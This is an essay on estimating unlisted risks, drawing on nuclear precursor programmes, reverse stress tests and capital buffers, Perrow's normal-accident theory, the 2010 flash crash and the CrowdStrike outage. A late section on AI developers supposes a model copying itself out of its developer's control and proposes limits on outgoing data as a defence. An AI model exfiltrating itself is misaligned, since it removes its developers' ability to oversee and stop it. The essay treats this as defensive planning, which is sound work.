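Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two generators doesn't start. If the other had a 1% chance of failing too, the event counts as a hundredth of an accident. Ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years add up to a tenth of an accident, or one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC has run a programme to identify and rank these events, called precursors, since 1979, according to its *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*.

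By this method, the risk at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The estimate since 1980 is roughly one accident in 17,000 reactor-years, close to the figure in the plants' own risk assessments. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, also found that accidents costing more than $20 million had become rarer since the 1970s. So the industry probably did learn from accidents, and Rose and Sweeting had too few meltdowns to detect it.

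Precursors are little help in predicting the rarest and worst events. For Japan, South Korea and India together, Wheatley and colleagues estimate 13.5 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, of which 12.1 come from the events of March 2011. The same estimate made a month before the tsunami would have been about 1.4. In the 2017 data, Chernobyl and Fukushima cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

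The method is also partly circular, because analysts usually rely on a risk assessment for the chance that a near miss would have become more serious. But it is useful for checking the lists. Wheatley and colleagues, citing a 2010 NRC report, note that the NRC's models had failed to capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

The 30% figure may be the closest we have to a measurement of how much a mature hazard list leaves out. After decades of work on one kind of machine, the list still missed a substantial share of events, though it included most of them. The figure counts events without weighting them by risk. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, so the missing 30% could be mostly trivial events or include a few very serious ones. Plant operators may also have known about sequences that were missing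 from the NRC's models.

The unlisted share of risk can also grow because engineers have used the list to reduce the risks on it. Camp observed in *Accident Sequence Frequency Analysis* that risk assessments had led to so many improvements at American plants that the events they covered had become extremely rare, and events left out as unimportant might now dominate. Suppose a plant faces 10 accidents per 100,000 years from listed sequences and one from unlisted ones, so that 9% of its risk is unlisted. If engineers then cut the listed risk to a hundredth, 91% of the remaining risk is unlisted. The plant is ten times safer, but someone who heard only the 91% figure might conclude that making the list had been a waste of time.

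### When the hazard is listed and the number is wrong

Raju's comparison shows that some frequencies were too low, but not why. The analysts might have missed a sequence, or they might have listed it and given it too small a probability.

The clearest example of the second mistake is Boeing's 787 airliner. When Boeing sought approval for the plane, it had identified the risk that the lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke, but it estimated that this would happen once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times as often as predicted.

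Three Mile Island is similar in part. The Rasmussen report, which brought systematic risk assessment to American reactors in 1975, had stressed that small leaks of cooling water posed a greater danger than the break of a large pipe, the accident regulators had worried about most. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open, and the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem. An NRC presentation calls the accident an "unlikely confluence of 'likely' events". The report had listed small leaks, even if nobody had written down the whole sequence. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the real lesson was how the failures interacted.

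At Fukushima, TEPCO had listed the tsunami as a hazard but almost certainly underestimated its frequency. At Chernobyl, the operators were violating procedures and running a test while the reactor was unstable, which is hard to express as a failure rate for a component such as a pump. None of the three largest reactor accidents is a clear case of a pathway that nobody had described.

Experts also tend to be too sure of their numbers. In 1976 two researchers asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. The committee that reviewed the Rasmussen report in 1978 was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. The NRC then stopped treating the report's overall risk estimate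 as reliable.

Some planners never calculate the probability of failure. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that engineers typically did not do so for new dams, although about one in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. The engineers did not need a longer list of hazards to know that dams can fail.

### Estimating the share of disasters that are new

Statisticians have a way of estimating how likely the next event is to be of a kind that has not occurred before. It is called the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom Good credited with the idea. If a record contains *N* events, and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about

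*N*₁ / *N*

The share of past events that are the only ones of their kind is a reasonable guess at how often a new event is a surprise. We can treat each past event in turn as if it were the latest, and it would have been new only if no other event in the record was of its kind.

More exactly, if kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that the next event after *N* events is of a new kind is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ over all kinds. The expected value of *N*₁/*N* is the same sum with *N* − 1 in place of *N*, and the difference between the two is small in a long record.

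To use the formula, someone has to decide what counts as a kind of disaster. A country might have had ten disasters: three river floods, a coastal flood, a dam failure that flooded a valley, a hotel fire, a forest fire, a ferry fire, a refinery fire and an epidemic.

| Sorting | Kinds that appear more than once | Kinds that appear once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | River flood (3) | Coastal flood, dam failure, hotel fire, forest fire, ferry fire, refinery fire, epidemic | 7/10 = 0.7 |
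| Coarse | Flood (5), fire (4) | Epidemic | 1/10 = 0.1 |

The fine sorting implies that the next disaster will probably be of a new kind, and the coarse sorting implies that it probably won't, even though the country is the same in both cases. If the sorting were fine enough, all ten disasters would be unique and the estimate would be 1. If "disaster" were the only category, the estimate would be 0.

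The estimate for the three largest reactor accidents also depends on how we sort them. If we sort them by what set them off (equipment failures and operator errors, a badly run test, a tsunami), each is unique and the estimate is 1. If we sort them by what happened in the core, Three Mile Island and Fukushima both lost cooling while Chernobyl had a runaway surge of power, so the estimate falls to a third. As with the dam, two accidents should count as different kinds if a planner would take different precautions against them. Someone who designs sprinklers for ferries should therefore use finer categories than a fire brigade might reasonably use.

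The method also assumes that the mix of disasters stays the same. But people fix the causes of past disasters, which makes repeats rarer, and invent machines that fail in new ways. Both tend to make the chance that the next disaster is of a new kind higher than the formula's estimate.

But even a perfect estimate would measure something slightly different from the unlisted share, because an event can be the first of its kind and still match an earlier description, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Estimating the unlisted share would require counting the events that matched no earlier description. For AI catastrophes there are no events to count, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

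## Reverse stress tests and capital buffers as protection against unmodelled losses

Even when regulators can't tell how much risk a bank's models miss, they can make the bank assume it has failed and work backwards to possible causes, or require it to hold enough capital to survive losses from any source. Regulators did both after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Starting from failure

An ordinary stress test starts with a written scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by a quarter. The tester then works out the bank's losses and checks how much capital it would have left. *Capital* is the shareholders' money, which the bank doesn't have to repay, so it absorbs losses that would otherwise fall on depositors and lenders.

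A stress test's result depends on the tester choosing a bad enough scenario. In 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, complained that firms' scenarios were too mild. According to Risk.net's *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the regulator thought the scenarios often assumed that market disruption would be short and ignored how risks outside firms' trading books might move together.

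The FSA's remedy was the *reverse stress test*, which starts from a firm's failure. It announced the requirement in December 2009 and gave firms 12 months to comply, as Investment Executive reported. The text of the rule is in the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (the PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, later took over the supervision of banks and insurers). It has four steps:

1. *Define failure.* A firm's business plan fails when the market loses confidence in it and it can no longer do business, for example because other firms refuse to trade with it. The FSA noted that this may happen well before the firm's money runs out.
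2. *Find circumstances that would cause it.* These have to include the failure of a major trading partner and the market disruption that might follow.
3. *Judge how likely they are.*
4. *Act if the risk is too high for the firm's own tolerance.* The firm may have to change its business plan. Senior managers must approve the results at least once a year.

This definition of failure would have suited Bear Stearns, which depended on overnight loans. A team that starts by assuming the bank's lenders have left soon has to ask how the bank would pay its bills.

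Working backwards may turn up a pathway that the planners had not listed, but they can still discount it at the third step. In 2006, a bank could have traced its own ruin to falling house prices, put the chance at 5%, and carried on.

The UK Actuarial Profession's *Response to CP08/24* argued that the FSA had not made a case for applying the test to insurers, and suggested calling it a "business model stress test" instead. The FSA included insurers anyway. The requirement remained after the FSA was abolished, and the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023) still tells firms to test their business plans "to failure".

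### The likeliest way to lose a given amount

*Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) gives a formula for the second step for a portfolio of investments. It defines the scenario to look for as the most likely combination of market movements, given that the loss reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the portfolio depends on several risk factors, such as property and share prices. Let *x* be the list of their movements, and *w* the list of exposures, meaning how much the portfolio gains when each factor rises by 1%. The change in its value is

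*w*′*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Assume that the factors follow a joint bell curve with mean zero. Its covariance matrix, Σ, records how widely each factor varies and how closely they move together. A scenario is likelier when *x*′Σ⁻¹*x* is smaller, so the task is to make that quantity as small as possible while keeping the loss at *K*, which means *w*′*x* = −*K*. The solution has the form *x* = *c*Σ*w* for some number *c*. Putting this into the loss condition gives *c* = −*K*/(*w*′Σ*w*), and therefore

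*x*\* = −*K*Σ*w* / (*w*′Σ*w*)

The portfolio's standard deviation is √(*w*′Σ*w*), so the chance of losing at least *K* is the chance that a draw from a bell curve falls at least *K*/√(*w*′Σ*w*) standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose a bank loses £3 million for every 1% fall in property prices and £1 million for every 1% fall in share prices, and fails if it loses £100 million in a year. Both prices have a standard deviation of 10% a year. If their correlation is zero, Σ*w* is (300, 100) and *w*′Σ*w* is 1,000, so the most likely scenario in which the bank fails is a 30% fall in property prices and a 10% fall in share prices.

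| Correlation | Property prices | Share prices | Chance of losing £100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30.0% | −10.0% | 0.08% |
| 0.25 | −28.3% | −15.2% | 0.16% |
| 0.8 | −25.7% | −23.0% | 0.47% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the bank should prepare for both markets to fall by about a quarter, and it is six times as likely to fail as at a correlation of zero. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) works through an example with a correlation of 0.25 and suggests changing the correlation and volatility to resemble those in a crisis. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how high to set the correlation, as with CDOs.

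Now suppose the bank also loses £2 million for every 1% fall in the dollar, but the dollar was left off the list. If the dollar varies as much as the other two factors and all three are independent, the most likely combination to ruin the bank is a 21.4% fall in property, a 7.1% fall in shares and a 14.3% fall in the dollar. The chance of ruin is 0.38%, nearly five times what the bank calculated. The formula can't reveal the omission because it only returns movements in the factors on the list.

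More elaborate methods relax the other assumptions. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) points out that such simple solutions require losses proportional to the movements in the factors, and distributions from the same family as the bell curve. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) assumes no particular distribution and instead draws on past market movements close to the scenario. This helps with turbulent markets, but not with a market that has yet to become turbulent.

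Preparing only for the most likely combination is also dangerous, because many others would cause equally large losses. *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) applies the same formula to a country's imports, with every exposure set to 1, and then generates other combinations of supplier failures that would cause the same shortfall.

### The European test of 2026

The largest recent exercise left the scenarios to the banks. In December 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) said it would ask 110 banks what geopolitical shock would cut their main capital ratio by three percentage points, according to Reuters' *ECB to quiz 110 banks on geopolitical risk impact* (2025). For example, a bank with capital worth 15% of its risk-weighted assets would have to explain how that could fall to 12%. The ECB chose a fall somewhat larger than the typical one in past European crises.

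The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) reports that banks wrote about wars, sanctions, broken supply chains and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that when a crisis in the strait came in 2026, some banks had scenarios that dealt mainly with tariffs.

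The test is a poor measure of foresight, so its result is weak evidence of another failure of imagination. The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which may not be the most likely one. The ECB also didn't say when banks submitted their answers, so some may have named Hormuz after the crisis began.

The banks' assumptions about their own behaviour are more worrying. Several projected heavy losses of capital but hardly any strain on their cash, although the two usually go together in a crisis. Many also planned the same responses, with 40% saying they would sell portfolios of assets and 59% that they would suspend or cut dividends. One bank can sell loans at a decent price, but the price will be much worse if dozens try at once. A supervisor can see this problem by comparing the 110 answers, which a bank working alone can't do.

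The ECB said the exercise would not change its guidance on how much extra capital each bank should hold, though weaknesses in a bank's governance might affect its requirements. *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, an academic's article in Central Banking, complains that no market shows what insurance against these scenarios would cost. Without such a price, the third step of the reverse test still depends on judgement.

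### Money that works whatever the cause

Capital is a broad defence. A pound of it covers a pound of losses, whether they come from mortgages, a war or a fraud that nobody has thought of. After 2008 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, strengthened several such defences in an agreement known as Basel III:

- *Risk-weighted capital requirements* demand more capital for riskier assets. A bank might need £8 for every £100 it lends to a business and nothing for £100 of safe government bonds.
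- *Capital buffers* come on top of the minimum. Regulators can raise one of them, the countercyclical buffer, during a boom and release it in a slump so that banks keep lending.
- The *leverage ratio* demands capital worth at least 3% of a bank's total assets, however safe they look.
- The *liquidity coverage ratio* requires enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

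Some of these rules are macroprudential, meaning they protect the financial system as a whole as well as single firms. Of these rules, the leverage ratio relies least on models of risk. In August 2012 Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued that it should play a larger role.

Haldane and Madouros (2012) note in *The dog and the frisbee* that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Bank regulators had instead made their rules more complex. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and Basel III was 616. A large bank's models might contain several million estimated parameters, many of them based on less than one full cycle of boom and crisis. With so little data, a complicated model fits accidents of the past as if they were lasting patterns, and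 a simpler one may predict better because it leaves them out.

One illustration used artificial share prices generated from a known equation. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple model predicted them better than a model with the same form as the true equation. The model with the true form needed more than 400 years of data to predict better than the simple one.

Haldane and Madouros also looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as having failed in the crisis, including banks that needed government rescue. Before the crisis, the failed banks' risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average. Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above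 7%, more than twice the Basel minimum, to guard against failure.

In contrast, among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, risk-weighted capital predicted failure and the leverage ratio didn't. Perhaps small banks are simple enough for the models to work. Or these banks may have bought riskier assets to make up for a leverage ratio they already had to meet.

This second possibility is the usual objection to crude rules. Suppose a bank has £2 billion of government bonds and the £60 million of capital that a 3% leverage ratio requires. It could exchange £750 million of the bonds for business loans without adding capital, because 8% of £750 million is also £60 million. The bank would be much riskier but have the same leverage ratio. Haldane and Madouros acknowledged the problem and suggested giving the two kinds of rule equal weight, so that each limits how far banks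 can game the other.

Banks do seem to respond in this way, though not enough to defeat the rule's purpose. Morgan, Choi and Holcomb, in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that banks under a new American leverage rule began moving into riskier securities around 2014, when regulators settled the rule, four years before it took effect. Overall bank risk did not rise, apparently because the banks most affected also raised their capital ratios. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang reach a similar conclusion in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, using a theoretical model in which the extra capital more than offsets the extra risk.

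Money and Banking, a commentary site, was less positive in 2025. It suggested that the biggest banks had taken several years to learn how to add risk without adding capital, since their average leverage ratio peaked in 2016 and then fell. It recommended that American regulators raise the risk-weighted requirement instead of lowering the leverage requirement. That fits Haldane and Madouros's compromise, because each rule compensates for the other's main weakness.

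### March 2020, September 2022 and March 2023

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic shut down much of the world economy. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for that year, published in February, assumed that American unemployment would rise to 10%, and by April it was close to 15%. No large American or British bank failed. Their stress tests had been about ordinary recessions, but they had far more capital than in 2007, and it could absorb losses whatever the cause. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical capital buffer to zero to encourage lending.

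This was only a partial test of the buffers, because governments paid wages and guaranteed loans, which kept many borrowers from defaulting. Many banks were also reluctant to draw on their buffers, even when regulators invited them to, because they worried about how investors would react. That reluctance made the buffers less useful to the economy, though they still protected the banks' creditors.

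The worst trouble was outside the banks, where investment funds and others needed cash so badly that they sold US government bonds, normally the safest thing to own. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of these bonds within a month. The leverage ratio made the problem slightly worse because it requires banks to hold as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, which discourages them from buying bonds in a panic. The Federal Reserve temporarily left government bonds and banks' reserves out of the calculation. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objected that the exclusion would make banks more leveraged.

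The British crisis of September 2022 also began outside the banks. Many pension funds had borrowed against British government bonds, called gilts, to buy more gilts, so that their assets would rise and fall with the pensions they owed. When gilt prices fell, they had to give their lenders more collateral. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and within days the yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point. Funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands for collateral. The Bank of England intervened on 28 September, buying £19.3 billion of gilts in just over two weeks.

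The Bank already knew of this pathway. In 2018 it had examined how such investors would cope with a sudden one-point rise in interest rates. It had identified the right mechanism, but the actual shock was larger and many funds could not raise cash fast enough. British authorities later told the funds to make sure they could withstand a rise of at least 2.5 points. This bigger buffer protects against a known danger, and it should also help if something other than a budget causes the next fall in gilts.

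Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, failed in March 2023 because of interest-rate risk, one of the oldest risks in banking. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low, and such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% a year, for example, falls by about 20% if the market rate goes to 4%. At the end of 2022, the bank had about $16 billion of shareholders' equity and about $15 billion of losses on bonds it meant to keep until they matured. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its accounts, so its leverage ratio was about 8%, higher than the level Haldane and Madouros had thought necessary.

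On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors, whose money was mostly uninsured, withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank. Together that was about 85% of its deposits. American regulators had exempted banks like this one from the liquidity coverage ratio in 2019. Meeting it would have helped, but the rule assumes withdrawals over 30 days, usually of no more than 40% even for uninsured company deposits. The size of a liquidity buffer therefore depends on somebody's scenario for a run.

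The bank's own models had shown that it was taking too much interest-rate risk. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve said that managers had responded by changing the models' assumptions, and it also blamed its own supervisors for acting too slowly. This was an unaddressed pathway, though an ordinary stress test could easily have missed it because interest rates stayed low in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, as they usually do in a recession. A reverse test would have had a better chance, since asking what would make depositors leave, and what the bank could then sell to pay them, would have identified the bonds as the problem. But the managers already knew about the bonds, and no test could have made them sell. Measuring capital at market value, as Haldane and Madouros preferred, would have been more useful because it would have shown the losses to everyone.

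### Working back from an AI disaster

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for reverse stress tests of AI developers. The nearest proposals are for finance, where capital is still a reasonable safeguard because the losses would be in money. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests in finance. According to Aveni, a company that sells AI software to financial firms, the Bank of England had confirmed by April that it was working on simulations of AI agents that all behave alike in financial markets.

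The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better and seeing where the story runs into difficulty. This method resembles an ordinary stress test because the writer starts with the policy and works forwards.

AI companies' safety frameworks also mostly start from lists of dangers. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of AI catastrophe, examined five of them. It found that they almost never addressed how likely the company was to miss a dangerous capability altogether, which is another instance of the catch-all problem.

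A developer could adapt the FSA's four steps fairly easily. It might define failure as "someone we can't stop is running a copy of our most powerful model". Working back, its staff might think of foreign spies, a bribed employee, a careless supplier or the model copying itself. In most of these cases, a very large file has to leave the company's computers. A strict limit on outgoing data would therefore hinder those cases, as well as thefts by people nobody had thought of. Finding a step that many pathways share is probably the most useful thing a reverse test could do for AI. The test would miss any disaster that doesn't fit the definition of failure, such as harm from a model that the company still controls. The formula wouldn't help, because there are no data for estimating how AI disasters vary together.

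A substitute for capital is much harder to find. Capital works for banks because their losses are in money, so one reserve can cover all of them. No reserve can absorb deaths in the same way. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the ability to respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha suggests commitments made in advance, shared protocols and permanent coordination bodies. A few organisations would pay for these measures while the benefits were spread across society, so Mengesha expects too little investment unless something changes. Banks have much the same reason to hold too little capital, which is why governments make them hold more.

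Other substitutes for capital would include a tested way to switch off a model everywhere it runs, hospitals and power grids that can work without it, spare vaccine factories, and stocks of protective masks. Each covers only some disasters, since masks won't help against an attack on the power grid and switching off a model won't help once someone has released a pathogen. A planner would need several of these reserves to get some of the general protection that a bank gets from capital alone, and would have to choose their sizes without the record of past losses that bank regulators can use.

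## Accidents from unforeseen interactions, and systems that depend on AI

The right size for a reserve depends partly on how often a system is likely to fail in a way nobody has listed. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who stressed how the failures at Three Mile Island interacted, thought the system's design could help people judge this. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in some systems small failures will sooner or later combine in ways that designers didn't plan for and operators don't understand in time. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are common.

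### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory rests on two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that a system's parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not intend and its operators can't easily see. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* contrasts an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle has no surprising effect at the far end, with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another. *Tight coupling* means one failure spreads to other parts before anyone can intervene, because the steps follow a fixed order with little slack and few substitutes.

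| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because their operators need time to work out what is happening and don't have it. A dam is simpler, so engineers can usually understand why it failed. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so someone can find another teacher or put off a decision.

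Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds a part that can interact with the others. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant. Part of the core melted, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) recount in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

### Three Mile Island as Perrow read it

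Perrow developed the theory while writing a paper for the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island. His article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes most of what went wrong on 28 March 1979:

1. Water leaked through a faulty valve into the wrong part of the plant's water-purifying equipment. This interrupted the normal flow of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor.
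2. Two valves on the backup supply were closed, because someone had forgotten to reopen them after a routine test. In this design the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes.
3. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
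4. Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. Pressure was falling in the core but rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates it, and no instrument directly measured the water level in the core. The operators' training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut back the pumps.
5. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted.

According to *Accidents, Normal*, the operators could easily have handled any one of the main failures alone. Together, the failures produced a set of readings that made no sense, and so many alarms went off that the operators had to silence some. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," Perrow wrote in his book, as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

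But Perrow's own article contains good evidence that people had foreseen the accident. In 1977 Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote a memo describing how operators might misread the pressurizer, cut back the pumps and uncover the core. That September, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did cut back the pumps after the same kind of valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wanted to warn every plant with this equipment. Their memo stalled in the customer service division, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island.

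Perrow replied that warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, much as Wohlstetter had argued about Pearl Harbor. American plants sent their regulator about 2,000 event reports a year. Some experts also feared that leaving the pumps on would cause a different kind of damage. The instructions Babcock & Wilcox issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be revised.

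This defends the operators well, but it gives less support to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident, since the sequence had already happened once and engineers wanted to change one instruction because of it. The operators had no description of the sequence, but Babcock & Wilcox had one and gave it low priority. *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (Hopkins, 2001) concludes that management failures readily explain the accident and that it was not normal in Perrow's sense, which, if correct, leaves Perrow's theory without its main example.

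### Foreseeing an accident without foreseeing its cause

Perrow held that nobody can foresee which combination of failures will cause a normal accident, though people can foresee that a system will have one. Michelson's memo is evidence against the first claim, but the second could still be true.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that a large system has so many possible interactions that some billion-to-one coincidence becomes likely, although nobody can say which it will be. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, which form about 166 million different groups of three. If each group has a one in 10 billion chance per year of failing together in a disastrous way, any given group will almost certainly never do so. But the plant has about a 1.7% chance of disaster each year, and about a 49% chance over 40 years.

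That answer depends heavily on a number I have simply assumed for the example.

At one in a trillion per group, the chance over 40 years falls below 1%. Counting interactions therefore can't show that an accident is inevitable. Someone still has to estimate how dangerous a typical interaction is, and Perrow's theory gives no way to do that.

Where the estimate is high, planners can act without a list. Perrow wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems, or to rebuild them from separate modules so that a failure in one would not spread. Dulac and colleagues add that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. The shipbuilder does need to foresee that the ship might sink, but that is much easier than foreseeing the cause.

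### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe American aircraft carriers, where young and mostly inexperienced crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck. They credit constant training, long-serving petty officers, and a rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flights without asking permission. When the navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks, the risks visibly increased.

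So effort matters, but these researchers picked organisations with good records, and others with the same habits may have had accidents. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also doubt that the examples are tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing. A sailor who stops a landing on a carrier almost always makes things safer, but a pilot who abandons one at a busy airport may fly close to another plane taking off.

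The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war might have begun. An official drove onto the runway to stop them.

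Sagan found enough close calls of this kind to favour Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues answer that the same records could show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. They add that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. The bear incident fits both interpretations because a safety device caused the false alarm and a person stopped it in time.

### Vague definitions and few clear examples

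Leveson and colleagues mainly object that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely. He placed whole industries on a chart of these two properties, but the chart predicts accidents badly. Aircraft are in the dangerous corner but rarely crash, while mining is in a safer one and has killed many people. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's position partly from its accidents, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". Leveson and colleagues would classify individual designs instead, because two reactors can differ greatly in how tightly their parts depend on each other.

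Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow was wrong to assume that accidents need failures. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed although every part had done its job. Accidents like this make Perrow's worry about interactions more serious, but they are more optimistic than Perrow about the remedy, because engineers can make a system safer without adding complexity, for example by removing a hazardous material or simplifying the design.

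Perrow thought normal accidents were rare. In 2011 he wrote in The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such accidents produce cascading disasters like the one at Fukushima. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he decided that Fukushima was not a normal accident, because TEPCO had ignored warnings. He also excluded Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and said that people had been warning of the 2008 financial crisis for years. In 1984 he had predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl happened two years later, but he attributed it to causes outside his theory.

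### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading is a better place to look for normal accidents, because programs react to each other faster than people can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index dropped suddenly to a low almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Most of the sudden drop reversed within half an hour.

American regulators traced the crash to an investment firm that began selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few new buyers.

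A simplified version shows the danger. Suppose other people trade *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times. If the volume in one minute is *V*, the next minute's volume is

*B* + 0.09*kV*

If *k* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*. If *k* is above about 11, volume and the program's sales keep growing until something stops them.

Then the trouble spread to shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too fast. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders at extreme prices that nobody had expected anyone to trade at. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from recent levels, including some at a cent a share.

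The selling program also had no price limit, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. But neither would normally move the whole market so far, so the interaction explains more of the fall. The general pattern was already familiar, because automatic selling had also triggered more automatic selling in the crash of October 1987.

The futures exchange's system stopped the fall by automatically pausing trading for five seconds when the price was about to move too far. Buyers returned and prices began to recover. The pause worked even though no one knew what had caused the fall. Regulators later added similar limits for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 these limits halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

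### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were crashing every time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one by one. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

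The update required CrowdStrike's software to check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had gone unnoticed for months because earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it, and because the company's checking tool was designed as if all 21 values would be present.

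The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 did involve an interaction between parts, but a simple lapse explains the disaster better. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages but sent this kind of update to everyone at once. A trial on a few ordinary computers would have revealed the fault within minutes. A similar failure had also happened before, in April 2010, when an update from another security company, McAfee, disabled computers around the world by treating a vital Windows file as a virus. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer at the time, was running CrowdStrike in 2024.

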